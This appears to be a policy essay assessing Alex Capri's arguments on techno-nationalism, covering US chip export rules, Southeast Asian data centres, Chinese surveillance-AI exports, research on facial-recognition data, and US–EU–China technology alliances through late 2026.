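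In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the leading American ones, even though the United States led in making chips by a decade or more. Methods spread quickly through published research, and the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, so a developer that follows the leaders needs fewer chips than they did. Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad and learn from American models' outputs.

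Chips matter more for how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. David Feith, a former US official, points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named chips as the main constraint on their AI ambitions. Huawei is beginning to ease that constraint. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950s already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This reduces the number of foreign chips DeepSeek needs, but it does not mean that Huawei can replace Nvidia, because serving users is less demanding than training a frontier model. Capri was right that chips give Washington leverage, but they allow it to limit the scale of Chinese AI more than its quality.

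### Southeast Asia's data centres

Capri expected Southeast Asia to feel this leverage most. In February 2025 he said that a country such as Malaysia wanted to trade with everyone but would have to choose who built its data centres and other critical infrastructure. Choosing Nvidia's chips would also mean accepting Washington's power to restrict them. He told ECIPE that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already had to choose between the United States and China, and that Malaysia, Vietnam and Singapore were likely to have to do the same. He expected the Trump administration to put Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and Mexico "under the spotlight".

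Their data centres were valuable to Chinese firms because American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to them but not the rental. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) covers guidance confirming that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere outside the United States. But as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, Commerce had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export. A Singaporean company could therefore buy an H100, install it in Malaysia and rent it to Alibaba, which could not buy the chip for use there itself.

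Washington closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its two main parts. First, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Second, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user's headquarters or parent company is American.

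Capri was right about Malaysia and Singapore, but the five newly named countries do not include Vietnam or Mexico. The immediate cause was less strategic than his account suggests. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that Washington wanted to stop companies such as Singapore's Megaspeed, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Stan (2026) reports in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put off adding Singapore several times until his department was criticised.

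Capri thought countries would have to choose a supplier, but the rule mainly makes data centre operators choose their customers. An operator can still serve Chinese firms below the limit, and online shops and social media companies have an exemption for their recommendation systems. The rule also favours American cloud companies. Amazon can bring chips into Singapore without a licence if its suppliers file regular reports, while a local competitor has to apply for one.

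Singapore has responded by trying to show that Washington can trust it. Its ministers asked for "trusted access" to advanced chips, and CNA's *Nvidia chip investigations* (2026) reported on 24 November that the government was working with the United States on a mechanism to help enforce the controls. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) had criticised Washington for assuming that other governments would readily trade sovereignty for American technology, but Singapore is willing to give up some sovereignty, at least while it has no other comparable supplier.

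Capri thought that open models might give such countries more freedom, and asked how much a country like Malaysia could run with DeepSeek's technology but without the best American chips. A Malaysian company can download and adapt DeepSeek's models without permission, so it no longer depends on an American developer that might have to withdraw its product. But it still needs hardware to run them. V3's weights alone take up about 670 gigabytes of memory, more than four H200s have, and those chips now need a licence. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, which would have avoided American suppliers altogether. Her office retracted the announcement within two days.

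## Surveillance AI, data and the prospects for shared rules

Singapore is bargaining with Washington over access to chips. Capri (2020) expected such partnerships to be based more on principle. In *Techno-nationalism and diplomacy*, he argued that technology would divide the world because democracies and the Chinese state disagree about privacy, free speech and surveillance.

### The argument from values

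Capri starts from techno-authoritarianism, a state's use of data and AI for censorship, surveillance and mass monitoring. He thinks this is incompatible with liberal democracy. Chinese companies sell the equipment for it abroad, and he considers that equipment difficult, if not impossible, to separate from Beijing's values. Democracies therefore have a reason to keep Chinese technology out, which splits supply chains further. They also have to write rules among themselves, because China obstructs digital standards that would protect privacy and free speech.

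Two projects from 2020 illustrate the argument. In August the US State Department expanded its Clean Network programme, which asked other countries to remove Chinese technology from their telecoms networks, mobile apps, cloud services and undersea cables. The department said thirty countries had signed up. In September Beijing announced its Global Initiative on Data Security, which condemned backdoors in products and "mass surveillance against other states". Capri suspected that Beijing's initiative was really meant to deter countries from joining the Clean Network.

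Beijing's wording left governments free to watch their own citizens, in keeping with the "cyber sovereignty" that Xi Jinping promotes. This appealed to other governments that wanted the same freedom. The Arab League signed a version of the initiative with China in 2021, and five Central Asian states did so in 2022. The Biden administration stopped using the Clean Network name but kept pressing allies to exclude Huawei.

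### Who buys surveillance AI

*Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025), a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, traces China's digital surveillance system to the Golden Shield project of 1998, a national plan that included internet censorship. The Chinese Communist Party now collects data from public and private sources and uses AI to interpret it. Weber expects China to remain a leading exporter of these methods.

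Capri's figures for the exports come from a Carnegie Endowment index published in 2019. It found AI surveillance in 75 of the 176 countries it examined, and Chinese companies supplied 63 countries. Huawei alone supplied at least 50. Capri gives several examples:

- Police in Malaysia wore facial-recognition cameras from the Chinese company Yitu.
- Bolivia installed more than 2,500 facial-recognition cameras.
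- Zimbabwe's government worked with another Chinese company, CloudWalk, on a system that identifies people in real time.
- Technicians at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China had built, reportedly found in 2017 that the network was copying confidential data to Shanghai every night. Beijing denied it.

The African Union case is about espionage, and the other three show who bought the equipment. None shows that Chinese technology made a government more repressive than it would otherwise have been. Zimbabwe's rulers had silenced opponents for decades before CloudWalk arrived. Capri also says there is a direct link between China's model and the repression of journalists in the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte. But Duterte's government mainly relied on prosecuting journalists and refusing a broadcaster a licence, neither of which requires AI.

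A more serious problem for the argument is that Capri's own map of countries using Chinese surveillance AI includes Britain, France, Germany and Japan. In the Carnegie index, 51 per cent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance of some kind, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies, partly because richer countries can afford more of it. A police force in a democracy can buy the same camera as one in Zimbabwe and still need a judge's permission to use the footage. The equipment makes surveillance cheaper, but domestic law has more influence on how the police use it.

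### From data to AI capability

Capri has argued that data adds to national power. *Geopolitics and the race for data supremacy* (Capri, 2022) called data more valuable than oil because using it does not use it up. A government or company can analyse the same records repeatedly for different purposes. In the February 2025 interview, Capri added that a state could use supercomputers and generative AI to develop powerful technologies from stolen data. His example was China's theft of American military secrets, including data on the F-35 fighter. The press had reported those thefts by 2009, long before generative AI, so they show that data is valuable to engineers but are little evidence of its value to AI.

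CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that China has an advantage in the variety of data it can gather, because it has nearly a fifth of the world's people and many ways of collecting data about them. This does not show that AI companies can obtain the data, or that the data improves their products.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested both points for facial recognition. A Chinese police department that hires an AI company may give it access to video from street cameras. The company uses the video to train an algorithm to recognise the same face from different angles, and can then adapt the algorithm for a shop that wants to track its customers. But police work could also occupy the company's engineers and hold back its commercial products, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

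The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that 1,095 of the companies had won at least one contract. They counted the software each company registered with the government and used a neural network to classify it as commercial, government or general.

Companies that win police contracts may be better than those that do not, so the economists compared winners with one another. They called a contract "data-rich" if the police agency's prefecture had an above-median number of newer surveillance cameras per resident, and "data-scarce" if the number was below the median. After their first contract, companies with data-rich contracts increased their commercial output by about two more products over three years than companies with data-scarce contracts did. Both groups gained whatever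 money and prestige a police contract brings, so this difference is the estimated effect of the extra data. Government software output also increased, so the police work did not crowd out commercial work on balance.

In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, a commentary on an earlier draft, Bombardini (2021) questioned the use of cameras per person to measure data. In her hypothetical example, Harbin has 10.6 million people and 100,000 cameras, while Daqing has 2.9 million people and 50,000 cameras. Daqing counts as richer in data because it has about 17 cameras per thousand people to Harbin's nine, although Harbin probably records far more faces. The published paper replies that a dense network records the same face repeatedly, which is what an algorithm needs, and it also tests the total number of cameras as a measure.

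Bombardini's other doubt is that police in heavily monitored prefectures might be better at choosing companies that are about to grow, and this is harder to dismiss. Beraja and colleagues found no difference in software output between the two groups before the contracts, which makes that explanation less likely. But the police could still have known about products in development. The classification was also imperfect. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly in about 72 per cent of test cases, though it was conservative in labelling products as commercial.

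The result is still good evidence that government data helped Chinese facial-recognition companies, but weaker evidence about competition between countries. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) reported that authoritarian states may have a decisive advantage in this field, but the study compared Chinese companies only with each other.

A related paper by the same group and a fourth economist suggests why the arrangement could last. Laursen writes in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that the paper found Chinese cities that bought more facial recognition had less unrest afterwards, and that the companies that supplied it later produced more software and exported more. Neither side has much reason to stop, because the state gets control and the companies get data.

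### Why the result does not carry over to language models

Street video is almost ideal for training facial recognition but nearly useless for language models, which developers train mainly on books and on text and code from the internet. Developers then improve the models with people's ratings or, as DeepSeek did with R1, with problems whose answers a computer can check.

Chinese officials hold other records that might help, such as medical files and court judgments, but companies cannot easily get them. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) found that, outside facial recognition, institutional and technical obstacles made it harder for the government to share data with private companies. Beijing has since set up a national data agency to improve data sharing. It also restricts the data used to train language models. Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, developers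 should reject any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful, a category that includes politically forbidden material.

The link in the other direction is stronger, because language models reduce the labour that surveillance requires. Camera networks and censors' archives collect far more material than officials can review, and a model can summarise it. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring protests against China in Western countries. The tool appeared to run on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. The Clean Network's proposal to exclude Chinese suppliers would not have prevented this.

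### Misuse by democracies, anonymity and truth

Capri told ITIF in April 2025 that anti-democratic uses of technology can occur in democracies as well as in techno-authoritarian states, and gave this as a reason for allies to work together on both rules and technology. His 2022 paper also covers democratic governments that obtain personal data from private companies and use it to influence voters.

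Capri's 2020 report discusses a court ruling that is a good example of democracies disagreeing about surveillance. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, which some 5,300 American companies used to transfer Europeans' data to the United States. The court held that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. Capri thought the ruling looked like retaliation for American tariffs, but the case grew out of a complaint that Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, first made in 2013, years before those tariffs.

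Capri has also questioned online anonymity, which he blames for problems ranging from fake news to fraud. In the February 2025 interview, he predicted a "stratification" of privacy, in which people's degree of anonymity depends on what they do online. A person might have to prove their identity to sell goods but not to read the news. He compared this to China's credit scoring, under which a low score might prevent someone from getting a loan or buying an airline ticket, and said he did not approve of how China used it. His comparison combines two different systems. Sesame Credit was a commercial score from an Alibaba affiliate, while the travel bans came mostly from a court blacklist of people who had not obeyed judgments.

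He stopped short of saying that governments should limit anonymity, but some already do. In July 2025 China introduced a voluntary digital identity. People can use it to register with websites without giving the sites their personal details, which the police ministry holds instead. That December Australia barred children under 16 from holding social media accounts, so platforms there have to estimate or check users' ages. Australia's aim is much narrower, but both policies make it harder to use the internet without showing someone who you are.

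In the 2023 paper on the AI arms race, Capri named authentication as one of the race's two key fronts, alongside semiconductors. Authentication means establishing that a picture, recording or text is what it appears to be. For example, a camera can attach a digital signature to each photograph. The signature is calculated from the contents of the file, so it no longer matches if the file is changed. This can show that a signed photograph is unaltered, but not that an unsigned one is fake, since most genuine pictures have no signature.

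Labelling AI-generated material is the complementary approach, and Chinese and European rules on it are surprisingly similar. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to make their systems' output detectable as artificial. The values behind the rules still differ. China's hidden label identifies the service that produced the file, which helps readers reject a forged speech but could also help the police find the person who made a satirical speech.

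### Rules among friends

Capri expected such rules to come from democratic alliances. His main examples in AI were a G7 pact and the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada created in 2020 to guide the technology in a democratic way. The Trump administration disliked multilateral bodies but joined the G7 effort because it could help counter China. The Global Partnership later merged its work with the OECD's, a group of mostly rich democracies, and neither produced binding rules.

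Capri was most confident in his prediction about technical standards, which determine, for example, how devices from different makers exchange data. Under a plan called China Standards 2035, Beijing hoped the world would adopt Chinese specifications for both equipment and "soft" technologies such as AI algorithms. Capri feared that this would spread practices such as social credit scoring, but predicted that American and allied campaigns would make the plan virtually impossible to complete. Washington was partly responsible for the problem, because American companies had stayed away from standards meetings after it put Huawei on the entity list, until the Commerce Department changed the rule in 2020.

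The campaigns had some success. An American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won the leadership of the International Telecommunication Union in 2022, succeeding a Chinese official. The strategy Beijing published in 2021 was also more modest than Capri had feared, since one of its targets was to adopt more international standards at home. He probably overstated the danger anyway, because a technical standard for storing facial images has no bearing on whom the police may search for.

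Trade rules have divided along different lines from those Capri expected. He praised the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, New Zealand and Chile, which covers AI ethics, as a way to promote digital democracy. China applied to join it in November 2021. He also doubted that a large group of World Trade Organization members could agree on digital trade. In July 2024 about 80 of them, including China and the EU, settled on a text, but the United States declined to support it. The members reached agreement by leaving out the hardest questions, such as the free flow of data across borders. Capri was right about how difficult those questions were, but China was not the main obstacle to the agreed text.

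### The rift with Europe

Capri forecast in 2020 that the United States and the EU would set aside their disputes over tariffs, defence costs and technology regulation to deal with China. The forecast held up for about four years. In 2021 the two sides suspended tariffs from their long dispute over Boeing and Airbus, eased another dispute over steel, and created a Trade and Technology Council, which later produced a joint plan for trustworthy AI.

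The second Trump administration reversed much of this. It put a 15 per cent tariff on most European goods in 2025 and threatened further tariffs over European technology rules. That December it barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped write those rules, from entering the United States. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days.

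Capri told ITIF that Washington's abandonment of its allies had surprised him, but he did not think it would drive Europe to side with China. Europeans would trade with China, perhaps more than before, but still saw it as a security threat, partly because of its ties to Russia during the war in Ukraine. He expected Europe, Canada and others to try to revive rules-based trade without the United States. He still thought Washington would need its allies to achieve most of its aims. In 2020, he had written that techno-nationalism would drive new alliances whoever won that year's election. That forecast failed because he assumed that shared values and a shared rival would outweigh the president's preferences.

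### Pax Silica and China's alternative

Washington's main technology alliance in late 2026 is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members promise to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The EU took part in the launch as a guest.

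This is techno-diplomacy as Capri defined it, but it is not an alliance of digital democracies. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies that offer money and energy, and the declaration contains little about privacy or surveillance. Membership does not guarantee Washington's trust. Singapore was one of the first signatories, but Washington named it in its November 2026 rule on advanced chips.

China has proposed rules that would include more countries. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. The timing resembled that of the two data initiatives in 2020, and China again appealed to developing countries that felt excluded from American arrangements. Beijing also supports a larger role for the United Nations. In February 2026, the General Assembly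 voted 117 to two, with the United States against, to approve the members of a scientific panel on AI that can assess risks but cannot regulate.

Direct contacts between the two governments have been rare and narrow. Their officials first met formally to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification, but it showed that the two countries could agree on a specific danger without sharing values. A more ambitious agreement would require much more trust, and at Shenzhen in November 2026 their leaders could not even extend a trade truce.

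### Does the race framing make matters worse?

Critics argue that talk of a technology race is part of the problem. *The Rise of Techno Nationalism* (2023), from the American think tank New America, says that techno-nationalist thinking about Chinese surveillance and the video app TikTok has often been at odds with how the technology works, and has encouraged harmful or partial policies. In April 2024, for example, Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and restricted the sale of Americans' sensitive data to buyers under Chinese control. But it did not pass a general privacy law, so American companies could still collect and trade much of the same data at home.

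Other critics worry about the effect on cooperation. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, observes that governments trying to win the AI race are asserting "AI sovereignty", the ability to develop AI with their own infrastructure, data and workers. This is dividing the rules for AI as well as the trade in it. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) likens such measures to trade policies that benefit one country at its neighbours' expense. In *Defense Dossier* (Triolo, Wortzel and colleagues, 2024), Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, describes an arms race with no winners.

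Capri has not answered these critics directly, but his writings suggest a reply. Xi has repeatedly called for self-sufficiency in strategic technology, and Washington has restricted exports to prevent it, so Capri is describing a rivalry that already exists. He also applies the term techno-nationalism to both governments. If military AI is a prisoner's dilemma, as he wrote in February 2026, changing the vocabulary would not help much. The two countries would need rules, and each would need a way to check that the other was obeying them. His hope for competitive coexistence leaves room for such rules, because it assumes that rivals can keep dealing with each other.

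This is a fairly good reply to the claim that the framing creates the conflict. It is less convincing if leaders misjudge what they stand to lose, because a government that overestimates its rival's lead will reject limits that would make both countries safer. It also does not answer New America's complaint about surveillance. In 2020 Capri treated Chinese equipment as almost inseparable from Chinese political values, which makes replacing the supplier look like a solution. A city that replaces its Hikvision cameras with Japanese ones has dealt with the risk of Chinese espionage, but its police can still watch residents just as closely.
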